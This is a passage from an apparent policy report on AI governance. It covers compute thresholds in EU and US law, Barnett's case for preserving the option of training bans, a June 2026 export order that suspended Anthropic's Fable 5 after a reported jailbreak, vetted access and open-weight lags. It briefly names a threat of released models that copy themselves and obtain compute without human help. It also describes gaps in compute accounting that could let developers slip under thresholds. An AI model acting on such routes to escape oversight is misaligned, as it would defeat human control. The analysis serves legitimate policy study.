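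## Legal thresholds based on training compute

Training-compute thresholds apply when a developer uses computing power to build a model, one step after chip licences, which affect who can get that power. The law sets a number of operations, and any developer whose training run exceeds it takes on extra duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents. The laws now in force use the threshold to identify the few models that officials most want to know about, and none of them bans a model for exceeding it.

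A developer can work out in advance which side of the line it will be on. Training a standard language model takes roughly

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to adjust the weights. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the threshold in European law and below the one in California and New York.

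### The laws and the pending federal bill

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block.

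California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The two laws impose similar duties, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (June 2026). Any developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large developers (in California, those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Illinois has since passed a similar law that adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

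There is no federal equivalent. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but it has since been revoked. The main proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. Its threshold is also 10^26 operations.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties | Who can change the number |
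|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Model reports; incident reports within 15 days; risk framework for large developers | Legislature, which receives regular recommendations |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Legislature; the regulator can make implementing rules |
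| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 | Similar, with audits for large developers and continuous outside assessment for the largest | A Commerce Department official, upwards only |

### Why legislators chose compute

Compute has practical advantages that few other measures share. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) lists the usual ones: it correlates with capability and risk, it is quantifiable, developers know it early, and outsiders can check it. A cloud company's bills, for example, show roughly how many chips a customer used and for how long, so outsiders can estimate compute without first deciding whether the model is dangerous.

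A high threshold also exempts small developers, since a university or an ordinary start-up will not reach it by accident. On the assumptions used earlier for rented chips, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s. At $2 an hour each, renting them costs about $140 million.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research finds models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP especially likely to cause a catastrophe. They discuss SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, most of whose supporters defended 10^26 as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. Laws often use rough proxies, but this one depends on how efficiently developers turn compute into capability, which keeps changing.

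### How the line loses its meaning

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and that better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor *r* each year. The number of months until it takes only 10^25 is

*t* = 12 × log 10 / log *r*.

At that point a developer could train a model with the capability using a tenth of the compute that triggers duties in California. The table gives the result for four rates within the range of published estimates. It also shows how low California's threshold would have to be after two years to cover a model with the same capability, and what a training run of that size would cost at $2 per chip-hour.

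| Fall in compute per year | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 | Threshold needed after two years | Chip rental for such a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^25 | $15 million |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 | $4 million |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 | $500,000 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 | $40,000 |

The last column shows the problem with simply lowering the threshold. A rule that starts at $140 million applies to a handful of companies, while one that starts at $500,000 applies to many start-ups and some university laboratories. Most of the models they train will be harmless, often because they are specialised, badly designed or built with old methods that need far more compute for the same result. The regulator would have to read all their reports to find the few about dangerous models.

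On Epoch AI's estimates, the European presumption covers GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, a much stronger model trained with about a quarter of the compute. Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP would cover Kimi K2.5, but also every weaker model trained with at least that much compute. The Commission can designate individual models below the threshold, but it has to know about them first.

A fixed compute threshold can miss dangerous models that were trained efficiently, and it can also become too broad as hardware gets cheaper. More firms can then afford 10^26 operations, whether or not their models are near the frontier. After critics of SB 1047 raised this problem, an amendment limited the bill to models that also cost at least $100 million in compute.

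The FRONTIER Act deals with only one of these errors. It requires the responsible official to consider advances in algorithms and hardware when setting the threshold, and to cover the models that present catastrophic risk. But the official may only raise the threshold. If developers learn to build a catastrophic capability with 10^25 FLOP, Congress would have to pass another law to lower it. The bill also requires a review only every two years, whereas Casper and colleagues suggest one every three or six months. If the compute needed for a capability fell 16-fold each year, it would fall 256-fold between reviews.

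### Capability that the count leaves out

Even an up-to-date threshold counts only operations used in training. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have also made models more capable by letting them compute for longer when they answer. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best result. Suppose that it produces a working attack on a computer system in 5 per cent of attempts, and that a program can test each attempt automatically. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is

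1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92.

Extra attempts at a problem don't count toward training compute. In Ansari's illustration, which isn't based on measurements, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that can reason at length or try repeatedly. There is evidence for the general point in o1-mini, a small model cited by Ball and Ramakrishnan. It beat many larger models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold.

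Unlike training computation, computation at use must be repeated for every hard task. Someone who needs huge amounts of it may have to rent a large cluster, and the provider could notice. The gap in training-compute thresholds is therefore less serious for capabilities that demand enormous computation each time than for those that need only a few hundred attempts.

Distillation also causes an accounting problem. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, which had learned partly from the outputs of a stronger DeepSeek model, R1. Casper and colleagues point out that this figure left out the cost of training R1. They would require developers to count such "teacher" models but exempt free, open resources made by someone else, because the history of those resources is often unknown. This exemption is practical, but it lets anyone who builds on a strong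 open-weight model start with a count near zero.

The FRONTIER Act adds the compute used in the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning that a developer applies to an earlier model, so a laboratory cannot split one project into two runs that each fall below the threshold. The wording is less clear about whether the original run counts when a ten-person company spends a weekend fine-tuning a model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Counting it would make the company a frontier developer, but excluding it would let anyone make a powerful model more dangerous without reaching the threshold.

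There are many smaller disputes about which compute counts toward a threshold. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and it isn't obvious whether the repeated work counts. It is also unclear how to treat compute used to generate training data, or a future model that keeps learning after release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends leaving out repeated computations and abandoned branches of a project. Casper and colleagues think this would let companies hide much of their development. A regulator can settle each of these questions, but companies near the threshold will have a reason to look for other ambiguities in the rules.

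### Barnett's closing window

A disclosure law can still work if it misses some models, but a single missed model may be enough to defeat a ban on dangerous training. Barnett asks in *The Closing Window* (2026) whether governments could still impose such a ban if they later decided they needed one. Barnett works at MIRI, which also produced the 60-fold estimate at the top of the range.

The regime he envisions goes far beyond any current law. States would prohibit training above a compute threshold. They would move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient or lets people spread it across many sites, and they would inspect one another to check compliance. People could keep using existing models, provided none was catastrophically dangerous. He counts a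 model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either.

The plan targets training because it is easy to detect. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, which is much harder.

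Algorithmic progress undermines the plan because it forces governments to keep lowering the legal threshold and eventually brings dangerous training within reach of clusters too small for anyone to monitor. To estimate roughly when the latter might happen, suppose the regime ignores clusters of up to 16 H100s. A cluster of 16, running for a year at 40 per cent use, performs about 2 × 10^23 operations, or a five-hundredth of 10^26. A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would come within its reach in 5.6 years if algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, 3.5 years at 6-fold, 2.2 years at 16-fold and 1.5 years at 60-fold.

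These times may be too short, because Gundlach and his co-authors found that some of the most important past improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones, and because the regime's own restrictions on research would slow progress if they worked. Distributed training, however, could shorten the times. If the owners of a hundred such clusters could combine them over the internet without losing efficiency, the gap would shrink from 500-fold to fivefold, and even progress of 3-fold a year would close it in about a year and a half. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the traffic, though he expects that skilled groups might evade detection.

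He lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint, and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse. Two of the five are continued algorithmic progress and new approaches to AI, including using more computation when a model runs, that make training limits less relevant. Nobody can withdraw a method that researchers around the world already know. The other three are developing a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing it, and releasing a model that can copy itself and obtain computing power without human help. The weights of leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and training leaves many copies on different machines. Even if a government deleted every copy, it could not prove to a rival that it had done so.

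He considers most of the hardware problems more tractable. Existing chips that have been lost track of would be difficult to trace, in his view, though inspectors might still find them. He expects new chips to be easier to follow as long as a few factories make them all. He therefore recommends tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated and developing reliable monitoring before there is any agreement to enforce.

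One reply is that the most capable models will still need the most compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan, critics of compute thresholds, accept that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold set today. The performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe also supports this view. If so, a regulator that monitors the largest training runs will usually see new dangers there first.

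This is a good defence of the laws in California, New York and Europe, which mainly aim to give officials early information. It is a much weaker defence of a ban, because Barnett's regime would hold the largest developers at a fixed level. They could no longer stay ahead, while any progress in methods that escaped the restrictions would keep helping developers below the threshold. Even if the largest developers kept their lead, that would do little to prevent dangers that depend on absolute capability.

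Barnett's case is weaker on timing. It depends on some model trainable on a small cluster being catastrophically dangerous, and nobody knows how much compute that takes. He admits that there are no clear points of no return, and concludes that governments should act early. A sceptic could conclude from the same uncertainty that they should wait, particularly before imposing the more burdensome measures, such as restricting research. The preparations he recommends for now are much less burdensome, and the case for them doesn't depend on knowing the timing. He also says that his analysis matters less for regulation that relies on liability or company reporting, and existing American threshold laws rely largely on reporting.

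### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace the compute test with a test of the developer. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this to banking, where products change quickly and many rules depend on the size of the institution. Frontier AI companies change more slowly than their models, and legislators can understand a budget more easily than a dispute about repeated computations.

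A company-wide rule can also cover risks that don't come from any single model. A laboratory might fail to stop a foreign government from stealing an important algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its security. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below a compute threshold, and get results that none could achieve alone. A spending test covers all of these cases if the developer spends enough to meet it.

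A spending test misses dangerous models that are cheap to train. If a capability can be developed for $4 million, a $1 billion spending test misses it by a wider margin than a compute threshold would. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly accept this limit, since they design their proposal for the frontier, where systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A spending test is a way to supervise the likely source of new capabilities, but it does little to control them once they spread.

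Revenue gives some indication of who can afford lawyers and auditors, but it is a poorer guide to danger than spending. A laboratory with billions from investors could train a frontier model and still have no revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the federal discussion draft Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 put its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The July bill instead uses both spending and revenue. It calls a frontier developer "large" if, over 36 months, it and its affiliates spent at least $1 billion on AI development and took in more than $50 million. "Very large" means at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue.

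All of these tiers apply only to companies with a model above the compute threshold. A company that spends $10 billion on many models, none of them above 10^26 FLOP, has no duties under the bill. The hypothetical laboratory with no revenue would have to report on its models and on safety incidents, but it would not need audits or a published risk framework. The bill also counts money spent on security and evaluation towards the spending tests. Casper and colleagues would exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, so that companies never have a reason to do less of it, though that incentive is probably weak with a threshold of $1 billion.

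Congress may not pass the bill in this form. In September it was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and any bill not passed before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will have to start again. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind on AI developers. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would let stronger state laws survive, but she had not released the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Pramila Jayapal, another Democrat, has proposed a different company test, which would require AI firms worth $1 billion or more to get congressional approval for a renewable federal charter.

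### Testing for the capability itself

The most direct trigger would be a test of what the model can do. Legal duties would apply to any model that gives an amateur real help with a pathogen, whether it cost $40,000 or $400 million to train, but not to harmless models. Efficiency gains would not weaken such a rule, and testers could account for what a model can do when it is given more computation during use.

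A legal threshold based on capability tests is difficult to apply because somebody must have the model before they can test it. A dangerous ability may appear partway through training, when it is hardest to measure, and researchers still disagree about which test results should cause alarm. If a developer's duties begin when it finds a dangerous ability, it also has a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful because the public depends on the large developers for much of what it knows about these risks. Barnett adds that benchmarks often miss important abilities. Like any other rule, a required capability test won't work for a small developer that no regulator knows about, because nobody will run it.

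A law can use compute to decide who must test their models and the test results to decide what happens next. The state laws already do this in a mild form, because large developers must explain how they judge whether a model has crossed their own risk thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would go further. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding, and violations could cost $10 million a day. The power would apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so the government would need authority from another law to stop an equally dangerous model trained with less compute.

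## The June 2026 order restricting Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Chip licences and compute thresholds apply before or during a model's training. In June 2026 the US government invoked export law to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two hosted models from the American developer Anthropic that were already in use. Within hours Anthropic had switched both off for everyone.

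Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which the company rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Under this arrangement, known as vetted access, the provider chooses who may use the full capability and gives everyone else a restricted version. Anthropic had previously limited its Mythos-class model to a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. The public version came less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level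 model for general use* (2026).

### From the order to the reinstatement

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

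Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause of the order was a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way around the model's safeguards. In the government's account, given by former White House AI adviser David Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

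Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. If so, a foreign intelligence service could get anything in that report elsewhere, despite the order. Anthropic ran these tests itself and has an obvious interest in the conclusion. It also says that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

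The government's position doesn't depend entirely on what Amazon found. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so a jailbreak that worked broadly would give the public most of what Anthropic was reserving for vetted partners. Anthropic said that nobody had found such a jailbreak but that somebody probably would eventually. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether a narrow jailbreak was reason to withdraw the model before someone found a broad one. Anthropic relied on monitoring to catch a serious jailbreak quickly, and argued that withdrawing models over narrow ones would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

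Distrust between the government and Anthropic made the dispute harder to judge. Earlier in the year, the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, noted reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. That is consistent with retaliation, but also with officials reacting to the one report they had received.

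Access returned in two steps. In the first, on 26 June, some organisations regained Mythos 5 while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and Anthropic described them as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure.

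On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Under the conditions in his letter, quoted in The Indian Express (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future releases, and report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

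Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions in July, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Anthropic kept the same division in September, making Fable 5.1 generally available and restricting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)).

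### Export law and a model that stays on its server

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, and the department doesn't have to publish the letter or invite comments first. It has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the tool was familiar but the breadth of this order was unprecedented.

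Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers cited in the letter. The first lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second lets it require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Concern about those countries is a weak basis for excluding a customer in Canada or a Japanese engineer in California. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person in the world.

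Another difficulty is that when someone abroad uses a hosted model, only the answers obviously leave the country. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things an order of this kind might control.

Model weights fit most easily into export law because they are the technology itself. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so controlling them alone would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees. The company might have needed some of those employees to repair the safeguards. A legal case could also be argued for controlling dangerous answers, since the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack tool might qualify. Lutnick's order covered access to the running model, which has the least certain legal basis of the three.

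The government's claim to control access depends on the meaning of "release". Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on the idea that answering a question releases a model. BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Its earlier opinions for cloud companies also support a narrow reading of the term. Mayer Brown counts three, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the agency's website in June.

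The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory can acquire part of a model's capability through distillation, without ever seeing the weights. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and others of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed export rule covers only the source code of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct that code from the version that a computer runs. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers don't become a controlled release just because a competitor could use them for distillation. The analogy is good but not conclusive, since distilling a model may be much more practical than reverse engineering a program.

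Legion LegalTech, a customer that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, but the legal uncertainty remained in November, when BIS claimed a similar power over rented chips. The November rule also lets BIS send new "is informed" letters about chip exports, according to WilmerHale, so one-off private orders are likely to remain part of American policy.

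### The separate control on model weights

When Lutnick sent his letter, American regulations contained a control designed for AI models, in the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The control required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, with a presumption of denial for most destinations. It applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) reports that BIS believed at the time that no existing model qualified.

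The rule exempted published weights, since anyone could already download them. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the most compute-intensive open-weight model, so the threshold would have risen as companies released open models trained with more compute. For example, if a company published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models below that figure would no longer need a licence.

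However, it measured strength only by training compute. Kimi K2.5 performs about as well as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, but its estimated training compute is far below 10^26, so its publication would not have raised the threshold. The rule would have kept restricting closed models that were no more capable than a freely downloadable one, as long as they had taken more compute to train.

The Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule two days before companies were due to comply with most of it, but the text stayed in the regulations. According to Holland & Knight, BIS formally removed the weights control with the rest of the rule on 19 November 2026. Enforcing the control in June would not have had the effect Lutnick wanted, because a licence for weights does not cover people who only send questions. The control would have mattered more if Anthropic had wanted to put a copy of the model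 in a foreign data centre, or if an employee had tried to take one abroad.

### Why the order worked so quickly

Measured by speed, this was the most effective control described so far. American officials began investigating Megaspeed over suspected chip smuggling in 2024 but did not list it publicly until November 2026. Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 in the afternoon and had switched off both models by midnight. The government had to notify only one company, which had a reputation, assets and lawyers, and the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

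Because both models were hosted, ending access required a change on the provider's servers but no seizure of anyone's property. Anthropic also had records to work from, because it required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 to study jailbreaks. Once Anthropic had built the new classifier, it could apply the classifier to every user at once.

R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues that export controls only work where there is a physical chokepoint, since inspectors track goods by serial number. The Fable case partly contradicts this, because Anthropic's control of its servers was a chokepoint and the government used it successfully in an evening. The order was much worse at separating the people it was meant to exclude from everyone else. An internet address or a payment card suggests where a customer is, but neither proves citizenship. A business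 customer may also have built the model into a sales tool or an automated agent that many employees use without logging in to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that they might have to trace all such indirect use by foreign staff.

Nationality was also a poor guide to the danger. An American criminal could have misused Fable 5 to attack a German hospital, while the hospital's security team could not have used it to defend itself. The new classifier instead blocks certain requests, whoever makes them. Anthropic's change to the software seems to have settled the matter, although Axios noted that outsiders did not know exactly how the company had satisfied the government.

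### What users and allies lost

Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5 when it had to withdraw the model. Most could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's, so the loss to each was probably small. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products had more to fix.

The loss to defenders is more serious, because helping them was the purpose of Mythos 5. Axios reported that the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to reverse the order. American organisations on the approved list waited two weeks for Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to restore access for its other partners, including those abroad.

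Nobody learned what standard a model has to meet, either. The government never published the order in the Federal Register, where it normally announces regulations. Another developer couldn't tell from the episode how serious a jailbreak must be to cause a shutdown, or what fix would end one. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points: how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to turn into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on at least the first two. A regulator could use such a scale, but a company that scores its own failures will be tempted to understate their severity. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process.

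The episode also gave foreign customers a reason to distrust American suppliers. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. Chinese open-weight models are the obvious alternative, since no government can withdraw a copy that a customer already has. The National Law Review reports that Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models, in mid-2026. Many of those users had surely chosen them for their price before the order. But the order gave foreign customers, including America's allies, the same incentive to find other suppliers that chip controls had given Chinese buyers.

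### Limited releases at OpenAI

A government can get a similar result without an order, as OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 shows. OpenAI showed the model to officials before launch and, at their request, released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The release came on the day that Mythos 5 partly returned. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step towards wider availability and said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" (Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the government choosing a company's customers.

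A staged launch avoids much of the damage of a recall, because customers don't lose a model they already use and the developer can correct problems while few people are using it. But the process for GPT-5.6 was no more open than the one for Fable 5. It followed from a voluntary arrangement under an executive order of 2 June, and a customer left off the list had no licence decision to appeal. A developer that has just seen a competitor lose its main product may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request.

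OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with a division similar to Anthropic's between Fable and Mythos. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying customers soon afterwards. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. The restriction on GPT-5.6 covered the whole model for a few weeks, while those on Astra and Mythos cover the most dangerous abilities for as long as the developer thinks necessary, so most users still get nearly everything they want.

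### How long vetted access can matter

Vetted access stops working when an equally capable model is available for download. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, measures how long that takes for cyber tasks by comparing open-weight models with older closed ones. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

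If the same lag applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, open-weight models would match them between early October 2026 and early January 2027. Anthropic had given partners a Mythos-class model in the spring, so counting from then would bring both dates forward by up to three months. The controls lasted 18 days, which is 8 to 15 per cent of a lag of four to seven months. Even if the order had denied the capability to foreign intelligence services, it would have done so for only a small part of the time before they could download something similar.

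The actual lag may be longer for the most dangerous skills. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from Moonshot, on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. According to The Decoder, it did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and couldn't complete the hardest stages of an attack. An overall score can hide such a gap, because a model may catch up on the easier tasks first. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without refusing, so users didn't need a jailbreak to use its full capabilities.

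The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the pattern. A laboratory that trains its model on a hosted model's answers will learn little about requests that the hosted model refuses. If this is right, safeguards and vetted access not only keep today's users away from a capability but also slow its spread to the next open-weight model. That would strengthen the case for them, though the evidence so far is one model's results.

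AISI warns against applying its cyber figure to other fields, with good reason. A program can check automatically whether an attack on software has worked, which gives developers an easy way to train and test the skill. Checking whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen is correct may take weeks of laboratory work. The lag in biology could therefore be longer, or it could be shorter if the necessary knowledge is already in published papers.

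### Using the delay

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, starts from the same pattern as Pilz and colleagues, in which a few rich developers get a capability first and it then spreads. She calls the period before the capability becomes widely available an adaptation buffer. Keeping the capability from everyone else would require controlling more and more people, and eventually anyone with a decent computer. She thinks governments should instead treat its first appearance as a warning and use this buffer to prepare.

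For software flaws the condition for success is simple to state. Let *L* be the lag before attackers get the capability, and let *f*, *r* and *u* be the time that defenders need to find a flaw, repair it and get users to install the repair. The defenders are safe from that flaw if

*f* + *r* + *u* < *L*.

A capable model mainly reduces *f*, and perhaps *r*. A browser that updates itself may have a *u* of days or weeks, well within even a four-month lag. A water plant's control system may go years between updates, in which case a better model for the defenders makes little difference. Publishing a fix also shortens *L* for anyone who hasn't installed it, as the experiment with Firefox's security fixes showed.

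Project Glasswing is close to what Toner recommends, since it gave defenders a strong model while most attackers lacked one. The June order interrupted that work. Moonshot and Z.ai could keep developing their models during those weeks, so restoring access later couldn't make up for the time defenders lost.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Jamie Bernardi and four co-authors, 2024) offers a more general way to choose preparations. It divides the route from a capability to a disaster into five stages: someone develops the capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Controls on chips, training and access act on the first two stages, and adaptation covers the rest. Society can try to avoid harmful uses, defend against those that occur, and remedy the damage when a defence fails. For a cyberattack on a hospital, that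 could mean prosecuting the gangs that sell such attacks, patching the hospital's software, and keeping backups and paper procedures so that treatment can continue. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to access controls, and recommends that governments repeatedly assess the risks, develop responses and put them into practice.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and they oppose drastic interventions based on the fear of a sudden catastrophe. They think restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies would be difficult to enforce and would create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, meaning many overlapping protections that don't depend on controlling the technology. The Fable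 order illustrates their worry about single points of failure fairly well, since one letter disabled a defensive tool in every country at once.

Their argument is much weaker for harms that leave too little time to adapt. Developers can often repair software within weeks and distribute the repair at almost no cost. Protecting people against an epidemic is slower and more expensive, because a new vaccine needs trials and factories, and better ventilation in public buildings would take many years to install. If a model made it much easier to start an epidemic, a lag of four or even ten months would end before most of those defences were ready, and one successful attacker could be enough to start one.

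Toner's approach therefore suits cybersecurity better than biology and, within cybersecurity, browsers better than water plants. Where defences take longer than the lag, restricting access can still save lives by delaying the danger, and governments have reason to start on the defences before any model has the capability. Vetted access can provide that delay only while the developers of the strongest models keep the weights on their own servers.

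## Releases of open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the controls that let Anthropic switch off Fable 5 in an evening. The developer can delete the original or change the licence, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights has a complete working copy and can keep running it, alter it and pass it on. The two main consequences, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Beyond the Binary* (2025), are that nobody can recall a released model and that users can get around its built-in safeguards.

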